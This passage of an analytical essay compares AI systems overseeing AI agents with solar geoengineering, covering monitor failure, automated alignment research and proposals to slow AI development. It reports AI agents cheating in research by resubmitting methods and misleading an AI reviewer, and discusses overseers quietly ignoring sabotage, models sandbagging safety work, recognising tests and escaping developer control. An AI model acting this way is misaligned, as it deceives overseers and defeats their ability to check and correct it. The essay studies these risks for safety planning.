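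The risk is greater for organisations that use AI to defend themselves against other people's agents. Imagine a bank whose AI monitors block thousands of attacks a day by criminals running a published model. If the monitors fail, the bank can pause its own agents, but not the criminals'. The attacks, which may have multiplied while the monitors were working, would continue too fast for human staff to handle. This is the closest counterpart to termination shock, because the people who lose the protection have no control over the hazard. The bank could still disconnect some services from the internet, though this would cut off its customers.

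Agents that escaped their developer's control, as OpenAI's briefly did in July 2026, would create the same problem, because a pause order affects only the machines that the developer can still find and control.

### An overseer with faults of its own

Solar geoengineering particles can have harmful side effects, but an AI overseer poses a different risk because it is itself a model whose alignment nobody can guarantee. It might behave well during a trial and differently afterwards. It could let certain kinds of misconduct pass, or report that a dangerous agent was safe.

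Ordinary measurements might not reveal that a misaligned overseer is deliberately ignoring sabotage. Suppose that 1,000 sessions are harmful and ten of them involve sabotage. An honest overseer that catches 80% of every kind of misconduct finds 800 cases. A misaligned one that ignores sabotage but is otherwise as accurate finds 80% of the remaining 990, or 792. Its overall catch rate is 79.2% instead of 80%, a difference a developer would easily attribute to chance. To detect the problem, the developer would have to test the overseer on sabotage separately, and the overseer would have to behave in the test as it does in normal use.

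Such an overseer was never preventing sabotage, so switching it off would cause no new sabotage. The harm would come from continuing to trust it. There is little evidence so far that AI overseers behave this way, but METR's investigators were not confident that they would have noticed if their own AI analysts did.

A developer may also lose trust in its agents and their overseers at the same time, because developers often build monitors from their own models. Claude Code can end up in a similar position by accident. According to Anthropic, the model doing the work will in most cases review its own actions if the usual overseer model is unavailable from the customer's provider or excluded by the customer's rules.

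Suppose the firm in the example discovers a serious fault in the model behind both its agents and its overseer. It suspects that 0.2% of sessions are harmful instead of 0.1%, and that the overseer catches 50% of them instead of 80%. The expected number of missed cases rises from 10 a day to 50. If the overseer had come from an unaffected model, it would still catch 80%, and the number would rise only to 20. Solar geoengineering doesn't have this problem, because the particles would reflect just as much sunlight even if scientists found that carbon dioxide warmed the planet more than they had thought.

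The firm could pause both systems the same day, but it would also have to doubt everything the overseer had already approved. Six months of work comes to about 9 million sessions, which the firm's 200 reviewers would need more than three years to read. They could read a random sample to estimate how much harm the overseer had missed. To find the individual cases in a reasonable time, the firm would need another AI system, built from a model it had some independent reason to trust.

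## Whether AI overseers could make themselves unnecessary

A company could lose its AI overseers without much danger if its agents reliably did what it intended. Nobody can yet build such agents, but AI systems may help people learn how. The safeguard would then have helped make itself unnecessary, which solar geoengineering cannot do.

### Masking a problem and removing it

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet without removing the carbon dioxide that warms it, much as a painkiller eases a toothache without treating the infection. However well the cooling worked, the world would still need carbon removal to end its dependence on geoengineering.

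Like solar geoengineering, an AI overseer that blocks a harmful command leaves the cause in place. But developers can use the same kind of model to study why an agent proposed the command, and to train that tendency out of later agents. This is automated alignment research, in which AI systems find and test ways to make AI systems behave as intended. Researchers can also turn incidents that an overseer catches into tests for future models. If the research succeeded, a developer might keep only light checks.

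*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sketches how such a plan might run. People first build agents that can do experimental work and confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims of their own. The agents then help show that the next generation is safe, which does the same for the one after it. People hand over the main responsibility for research once agents outperform them at every relevant task.

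The plan would make overseers unnecessary only if three premises are true:

1. AI systems can do the research.
2. People can tell good results from bad ones.
3. The results carry over to stronger systems.

If AI systems turned out to be poor researchers, the overseers would stay in place. Poor human judgement would be more dangerous, because a developer that wrongly believed it had solved alignment might remove the overseers while it still needed them.

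### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI can do alignment research. The study came out of the Fellows Program at Anthropic, an AI company. The researchers chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, such as deception, leaking private information and agreeing with a user's mistakes. For each failure, five agents built on the model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to train the failure out of a small open model.

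In each round, an agent looked at earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored it.

Each test measured how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one the training had closed. Chen and colleagues combined the shares from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third therefore scored zero. The team also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

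For all ten failures, the leading method beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than the original model in almost every case in audits where another AI system tried to provoke the failure. But when agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

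For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The highest of 150 noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. They also compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they did not, and found that the human idea made no difference.

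The agents were also cheap, at about $4 an hour each for the use of the model. Running five of them for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips for training. The study paid researchers $150 an hour, so eight hours of one researcher's work cost $1,200.

These results are good evidence that AI systems can search for fixes once people have decided what counts as a fix. They also show that AI systems doing research need to be monitored. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its plans. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the figure includes only the cheating that the monitor recognised. A developer that uses AI research to make its AI overseers unnecessary therefore starts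 by relying on them to monitor that research too.

### Research that nobody can score

A proof or a program can be checked against clear criteria, but whether an experiment on one model shows how another will behave in real use is a matter of judgement, and experts may disagree. Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Alignment research includes many such tasks because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it does harm. Researchers have to measure something else, such as honesty in a test, and then decide how much they can infer from the result.

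Their warning applies even if none of the AI researchers is scheming. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

Human scientists make undetected mistakes too, but later experiments usually expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, and physicists gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. In alignment, a mistake could stay hidden until a misaligned system is released.

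Sound results can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that a new model is not scheming. To put invented numbers on it, let the odds of scheming start at 1 to 1 and let each paper halve them. If the papers are independent, the odds end at 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten rely on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that they show nothing if it is. The probability of scheming is then

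0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

This is about 50 times as high, and an eleventh paper with the same assumption would barely change it. Papers by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, and there may be too many for people to trace how they depend on each other.

Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, people still have to decide what to measure and what the measurements mean.

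An AI doing research might also hold back effort whenever it recognised a task as safety research. A developer could detect this on coding tasks with clear grades by presenting matched tasks as ordinary research and comparing the scores. On a new, open-ended problem, the developer would have neither grades nor matched tasks, and could easily mistake low effort for slow progress on a hard question. Chen and colleagues' agents did well on safety work, but only on work that a program could score.

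### From one generation to the next

A method that works on current models helps end the need for overseers only if it also works on future ones. The models up to 4.7 times as large were still far weaker than the leading ones. In a test closer to the real plan, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples.

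This was a small step up, from 156 to 158 on an index of general capability. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the study's score covered only the ten failures it examined. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Optimists reply that the plan needs only small steps, because an aligned model can monitor and correct a successor that is only slightly stronger, and that successor can then do the same for the next. The plan would still require many successful handovers in a row. If each handover had a 95% chance of success, independently of the others, all of the first ten would succeed about 60% of the time. At 99% each, that figure would be about 90%. People might notice and repair a failed step, which would improve these odds, but an unnoticed fault could pass from one model to the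 next.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, doubts that early success is a good guide to aligning more capable systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he describes current models as pretty well aligned. But people can still read what those models do and spot problems, and the misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to verify. Overseers could not reliably check a system smarter than themselves, so they would have to get its training right without being able to confirm that they had. Hubinger mainly fears that a misaligned model would sabotage alignment research and align its successor with itself.

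If models can recognise tests, developers will find it harder to judge when they can safely do without overseers. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a lecture by Paul Christiano, who heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano said that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. A model that did this well could pass every test researchers designed. A government phasing out solar geoengineering could at least measure the carbon dioxide in the air to find out how much warming the particles were still masking, but AI developers have no comparable way to measure whether they still need overseers.

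### How far its supporters trust the plan

Hubinger calls handing the hard problems of alignment to AI systems "a very good plan", but thinks people still have to work on them too. He expects automation to be gradual, so alignment research may still need a lot of human work when the hard problems arrive. The AI systems doing the research also have to be aligned, which may require solving some of the same problems first. People who have never worked on a problem can't say what they want automated or give useful feedback on the results. And if developers are racing each other, the AI systems may not have enough time to do the research.

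Christiano is more pessimistic about current methods. According to the summary in *Paul Christiano*, a long interview (Patel, 2026), he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution while automation speeds up AI development. They may have little time, since Christiano thinks there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

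*Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Geoffrey Irving, on the other side, signalled strong disagreement. Irving also co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, so a researcher can think automating alignment is harder than people assume and still expect alignment to be solvable. If Yudkowsky is right about institutions, even a correct answer from an AI researcher might not help, because somebody would still have to recognise it and act on it.

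Yudkowsky also co-wrote a broader warning from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) says that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's understanding or methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. That forecast alone doesn't refute automated alignment research, which is an attempt to replace today's methods. But it does imply that people need to have the new methods, and be able to trust them, before anyone builds superintelligence.

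### Whether the hope of rescue weakens caution

Critics of solar geoengineering worry that it would make governments less willing to cut emissions. The prospect of AI solving alignment could similarly make AI developers less willing to slow down. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm. Slowing down would halve that chance but have drawbacks equivalent to 30 units of harm. It would prevent 50 units on average, so it is worthwhile. If the developer believes there is a 60% chance that AI systems will solve the problem anyway, slowing down appears to prevent only 20 units, so the developer doesn't do it. But if the true chance of a solution is 20%, slowing down would have prevented 40 units, and the developer should have done it.

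Slowing down would also give automated research more time to succeed, so the two need not be alternatives, as this example treats them. Chen and colleagues note that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days. An experiment that takes 30 minutes can run 48 times a day, while one that takes five days can run 73 times a year on the same equipment. AI's abilities, which developers can measure faster, could then advance faster than alignment, so a developer that believed in the plan would have a good reason to slow down.

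There seems to be no direct evidence on which effect is stronger, as no study measures whether companies that expect more from automated alignment research take fewer other precautions. The plan's best-known supporters still want other precautions. Hubinger wants human research on the hard problems to continue. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Christiano's view that developers should pause progress on new algorithms until security and alignment are ready. But both men have spent years working on alignment, so their views are a poor guide to how executives and investors respond to the prospect of automating it.

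Developers who plan to slow down only if the AI researchers visibly fail would be leaving that decision until it was hardest to carry out. Christiano told Patel that slowing down in the middle of rapid automated progress would be very painful and require large sacrifices, partly because somebody might steal the powerful models, or the techniques for building them, while their developer held them back. He also doubts that companies assess risk well enough yet to notice when things start to go wrong.

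The most immediate risk may be that a company loses the people it would need to fall back on. A manager who learns that AI researchers cost $4 an hour and do no better when given a human idea has an obvious reason to hire fewer people. Chen and colleagues instead conclude that people should choose or build the tests and refine the methods the agents find. A company that dismissed the people who could do this would save money on research but lose much of its ability to tell whether the research was right.

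In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which challenges people can leave to an aligned superintelligence. They consider challenges that arise early and opportunities that close early. Alignment is the clearest early challenge, because no aligned superintelligence will exist until somebody solves it. People and weaker AI systems would have to do that work, and a company that had dismissed its human researchers might need years to train new ones.

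## When a new dependence is worth accepting, and how to keep a way out

A risky safeguard can be the right choice if the disaster it prevents would be worse. People make this case for both solar geoengineering and using AI to oversee AI. The argument is persuasive when the only options are the safeguard and the disaster, so it matters whether somebody could still create a third.

### The lesser evil

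The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, examined the reasoning behind Crutzen's essay and named it the "Arm the Future" argument. Its proponents accept that emission cuts are by far the best response to climate change, but say that countries have made little progress on them and probably won't make much more soon. In fifty years or so, people may therefore have to choose between a climate catastrophe and solar geoengineering. Geoengineering would be the less bad option, but it will be available only if somebody has done the research, so proponents conclude that the research should begin now.

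In *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable*, Preston (2011) considers whether this kind of argument is a reason to set aside the presumption against geoengineering in environmental ethics. He thinks that presumption is strong enough to make geoengineering almost "unthinkable".

Gardiner objects that nobody faces that choice yet. Someone who sees a toddler drowning in a pond should pull the child out, but someone who only expects a toddler to fall in can build a wall around the pond. Governments that expect a climate emergency could similarly pay for a crash programme to develop cheap clean energy, stockpile solar panels or prepare to help refugees. The argument doesn't show that geoengineering research is better than any of these.

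Preparing for the emergency could also help to cause it, if research into solar geoengineering made governments less willing to cut emissions. Gardiner adds that large projects tend to continue once they have begun, partly because they create institutions whose job is to promote them.

The people who fail to cut emissions are mostly not the people who will have to choose whether to use solar geoengineering. Gardiner thinks a generation that endangers its successors owes them more than a risky way out. It might owe them a large compensation fund, or have to run greater risks itself. It would owe still more if it had let the danger grow partly because it knew its successors would have a last resort. He compares the argument for preparing that last resort to the reasoning of a family that expects climate chaos and trains its children to fight for food when it could be helping to prevent the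 chaos.

One reply is that people who cause an emergency should still respond to it, and that responding doesn't remove their responsibility for the harm. A driver who causes a crash should call an ambulance and still owes the victims compensation. Another reply is that the alternatives serve different purposes. A stockpile of solar panels could not cool the planet within a few years, and governments can work on prevention and prepare for emergencies at the same time. Spending on solar geoengineering research is also far too small to have taken much money from emission cuts.

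The evidence on whether research weakens the will to cut emissions is mixed. Betz (2011), in *The case for climate engineering research*, sets out the argument's assumptions without endorsing or rejecting them, so readers can see which objections would undermine it. Gardiner concludes only that the argument is far from decisive, not that the research is wrong. His point about responsibility still holds despite the replies. A generation that starts injections because it failed to cut emissions should also pay for the way out.

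### Did anyone have to outrun the reviewers?

The case for AI overseers has the same form. Nobody can yet build agents that need no checking, and people cannot read everything that today's agents do. Developers must therefore either leave most of it unread or have AI read it, and the second option is less bad.

This is correct for the sessions that agents are running today. But it assumes the number of sessions is fixed, when in fact developers decide how many to run. Gardiner's objection that the choice isn't forced is stronger for AI than for the climate, because a company can reduce the work it gives its agents at any time.

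His worry about preparation applies too. Tools such as Anthropic's auto mode increase the amount of work that only AI can check. If oversight failed, the harm could also fall on others, including customers and the public. But that harm might come within months or years, when the people who made the decision could still be held responsible.

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, so that society would have "the option to buy time", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

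Slower deployment is therefore a real alternative if the whole industry adopts it, but it is expensive for a company acting alone. Such a company can still slow deployment where a failure would be worst, for instance by keeping agents away from live customer data until people can review what the agents do with it.

### Refusing to start

Governments can still refuse solar geoengineering altogether. Biermann, Oomen and colleagues (2022), in *Solar geoengineering*, propose an international non-use agreement. Governments that signed it would promise to:

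- stop their national funding agencies from supporting development of the technology;
- ban outdoor experiments in areas under their jurisdiction;
- refuse patents on it;
- not deploy it, even if someone else developed it;
- oppose its acceptance as a policy option in international institutions.

The agreement would still allow general climate research. It would bind only the countries that signed, and could be permanent or temporary.

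Biermann and colleagues' main reason for refusing solar geoengineering is political. Somebody would have to decide where to inject particles, how much and for how long to cool the planet, and who should pay for any harm. They argue that a fair system would give the most vulnerable countries a collective veto, which powerful states are unlikely to accept. The UN Security Council could not enforce a decision against any of its five permanent members. They cite the moratorium on mining in Antarctica and the ban on substances that destroy the ozone layer as precedents for refusal.

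Some researchers share this concern for poor countries but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that these countries would be among the first to suffer from severe warming, so rich countries may owe them research into anything that could limit it. Biermann and colleagues reply that relief from heat does not justify excluding people from the decision. But vulnerable countries have no veto over other countries' emissions either, so refusing geoengineering would also leave them exposed to a danger they didn't choose. This supports the warning from Wieners and colleagues that rejecting the technology also has risks.

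A non-use agreement could also make termination shock more likely if it failed to stop everyone. Suppose one country refused to sign, began injections and masked 1 °C of warming before its programme collapsed. The signatories would have promised not to deploy the technology, so they would probably have no aircraft ready to take over. An exception allowing them to restart a failed programme and phase it out would help, but they would then have to develop and maintain equipment that the agreement is meant to prevent.

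The agreement would work best if the countries most able to use solar geoengineering joined before anyone started. If only countries with no plans to use it signed, their signatures would still make the technology less respectable, as the agreement's supporters hope, but would do little to prevent its use.

### Slowing down instead

AI developers can no longer choose not to start, but they could slow down. Anthropic's chief executive argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build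 advanced AI first.

His proposed law would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. This would give people time to test whether monitors designed for the old model still worked on the new one before it helped build a successor. But existing agents would run just as many sessions, so people would still be unable to read most of them.

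In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that if the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are very uncertain. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait, and would prefer to pause AI research and development while trying to negotiate a slowdown with China.

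Anthropic has already promised to try a 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice is to stop. Slowing down also doesn't prove that oversight is good enough. Sienicki and Sienicki note that the gap between what AI can do and what people can control may already be unsafe, even if it has stopped growing.

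David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, objects to Amodei's plan from the other side. He called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In September he had also asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

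A company can cut its own agents' work without a new law, but it can't make its rivals do the same. The objection about costs applies more strongly to audits and resident evaluators, which a small company would find harder to afford, than to the waiting period, which would cover only leading models with significantly greater abilities. Safety advocates want rules to reach smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and alter. That would close a gap but add to the burden Sacks describes.

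Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. By early December the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed no new law.

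### Six ways to make leaving easier

The option-value example showed that an exit is useful only while leaving does less harm than staying. Six rules could help keep the harm of leaving below the harm of staying. They are still only proposals for solar geoengineering, because nobody has started a programme. AI developers already partly follow some of them.

| Rule | Solar geoengineering | AI oversight |
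|---|---|---|
| Limit what the safeguard hides | Mask only as much warming as could safely return at once | Cap the work that no person reviews (proposed) |
| Plan the exit before starting | Agree on a phase-out and pay for carbon removal | Set rules for short outages (in use) and for permanent loss (proposed) |
| Keep a tested fallback | Keep spare aircraft in several countries | Have people read samples (in use) and practise taking over (proposed) |
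| Use overseers of different origin | Have separate teams measure the effects | Add probes and outside evaluators (in use at some companies) |
| Preserve readable reasoning | No counterpart | Keep models reasoning in text (common now, but not guaranteed) |
| Rehearse withdrawal | Hand injections to another fleet for a month | Switch overseers off for a day (proposed) |

A strict limit means giving up much of the benefit. Parker and Irvine thought about 0.4 °C of masked warming could safely return at once. If warming peaked at 3.1 °C, a programme of that size would still leave 2.7 °C. The company with 200 reviewers would have to give up 84% of its agents' work if people had to read all of it, but far less if the limit covered only sessions that could do serious damage.

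A serious exit plan for solar geoengineering would be expensive. If carbon removal cost $100 a tonne, removing a net 10 billion tonnes a year would cost at least $1 trillion annually, about half of what the world invested in clean energy in 2025. In the earlier example, removal would have to continue at that rate for 94 years. A government that had to secure all the money first might never start injecting particles, even if starting was the right choice. It could instead commit to paying for some removal each year it injected particles, which would at least make the debt visible in its budget.

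An exit plan for AI oversight would cost much less to write than one for solar geoengineering. A company could list which agents should stop first, connect a replacement overseer in advance and name the person who can order a pause. The public documents that Carlucci and colleagues studied did not include these measures. The larger cost would come later, when the plan requires managers to stop profitable work.

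A human fallback needs regular practice. Suppose the 200 reviewers spent one day a week, a fifth of their working time, reading sessions without seeing the AI's verdict. At 40 sessions each, they would read 8,000 a week, of which eight would be harmful if the rate was 0.1%. The average reviewer would see a real case only once in 25 weeks, too seldom to stay in practice. The company would therefore have to add faulty sessions on purpose and measure how many the reviewers found.

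Adding a second overseer whose errors are unrelated to the first's catches more misconduct but also raises more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless transcripts, together they flag 9.75%. In a million transcripts, nearly all harmless, they would raise about 47,500 more false alarms than one overseer would. Checking these at ten minutes each would take around 1,000 more working days. If the second overseer came from another company, the developer might also have to show its private work to a competitor. Using outside evaluators avoids some of that problem, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them.

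If models that reasoned in internal numbers turned out to be cheaper or more capable, a developer that insisted on readable reasoning would be at a disadvantage. This rule therefore depends more than the others on an agreement between developers. UK AISI advises developers to preserve the oversight methods that work now and to invest in newer ones as fallbacks.

If the company rehearsed a handover by switching off its AI overseers for one day every three months and running only the sessions that people could read, it would lose 84% of four days' work, or just under 1% of a year's. People might miss some harm that the AI would have caught, so the company should begin with low-risk work. Managers would learn from the rehearsals how long a handover took and which agents they could not stop without causing trouble.

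Anthropic's 14-day wait, which Lifland values partly as practice, is probably the closest thing to a rehearsal so far. It would test whether the company can do without its newest model for one kind of research, but not whether it can do without AI overseers.

Countries could rehearse a handover of solar geoengineering more easily than the danger of termination shock suggests. A one-month halt would cause hardly any warming, so one country's fleet could stop while another's took over, and there would be time to correct mistakes. This would test the backup, but only carbon removal could show whether the world could manage without the reflective particles.

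### A rule for deciding

Whether a safeguard is worth starting can depend on how long people expect to need it. Suppose a safeguard prevents 2 units of harm a year, after subtracting any harm it does while running. Each year there is a 1% chance that something forces it to stop. The hidden harm grows over time, so a forced stop would do 5 units of harm if it came in the first year, 10 in the second, and so on.

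| Year | Harm prevented | Harm from a forced exit | That harm × 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
| 40 | 2 | 200 | 2 |
| 80 | 2 | 400 | 4 |

Until year 40, each year of use does more good than harm on average. After that, it does more harm than good, and people should stop using the safeguard if stopping would do little enough harm. If they kept the hidden harm from growing after year 20, the expected loss would stay at 1 unit a year, and the safeguard would remain worthwhile for as long as they needed it. Similarly, in Hartzmark and Shue's much more detailed model, the small gain from solar geoengineering can become a loss when termination is likely and does great damage.

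People should accept a new dependence if the safeguard is likely to prevent more harm, over the whole time they expect to need it, than the sum of the harm it does while running, the burden of a planned exit, and the harm of a forced exit multiplied by the probability of one. They should estimate the burden of a planned exit for the time when they expect to leave, because it may be far greater then than at the start. They should also compare the safeguard with their best alternative, such as faster emission cuts or fewer AI agents, and not only with doing nothing. If nobody can even roughly estimate the harm of a forced exit, they should keep the harm that the safeguard hides small until somebody can.
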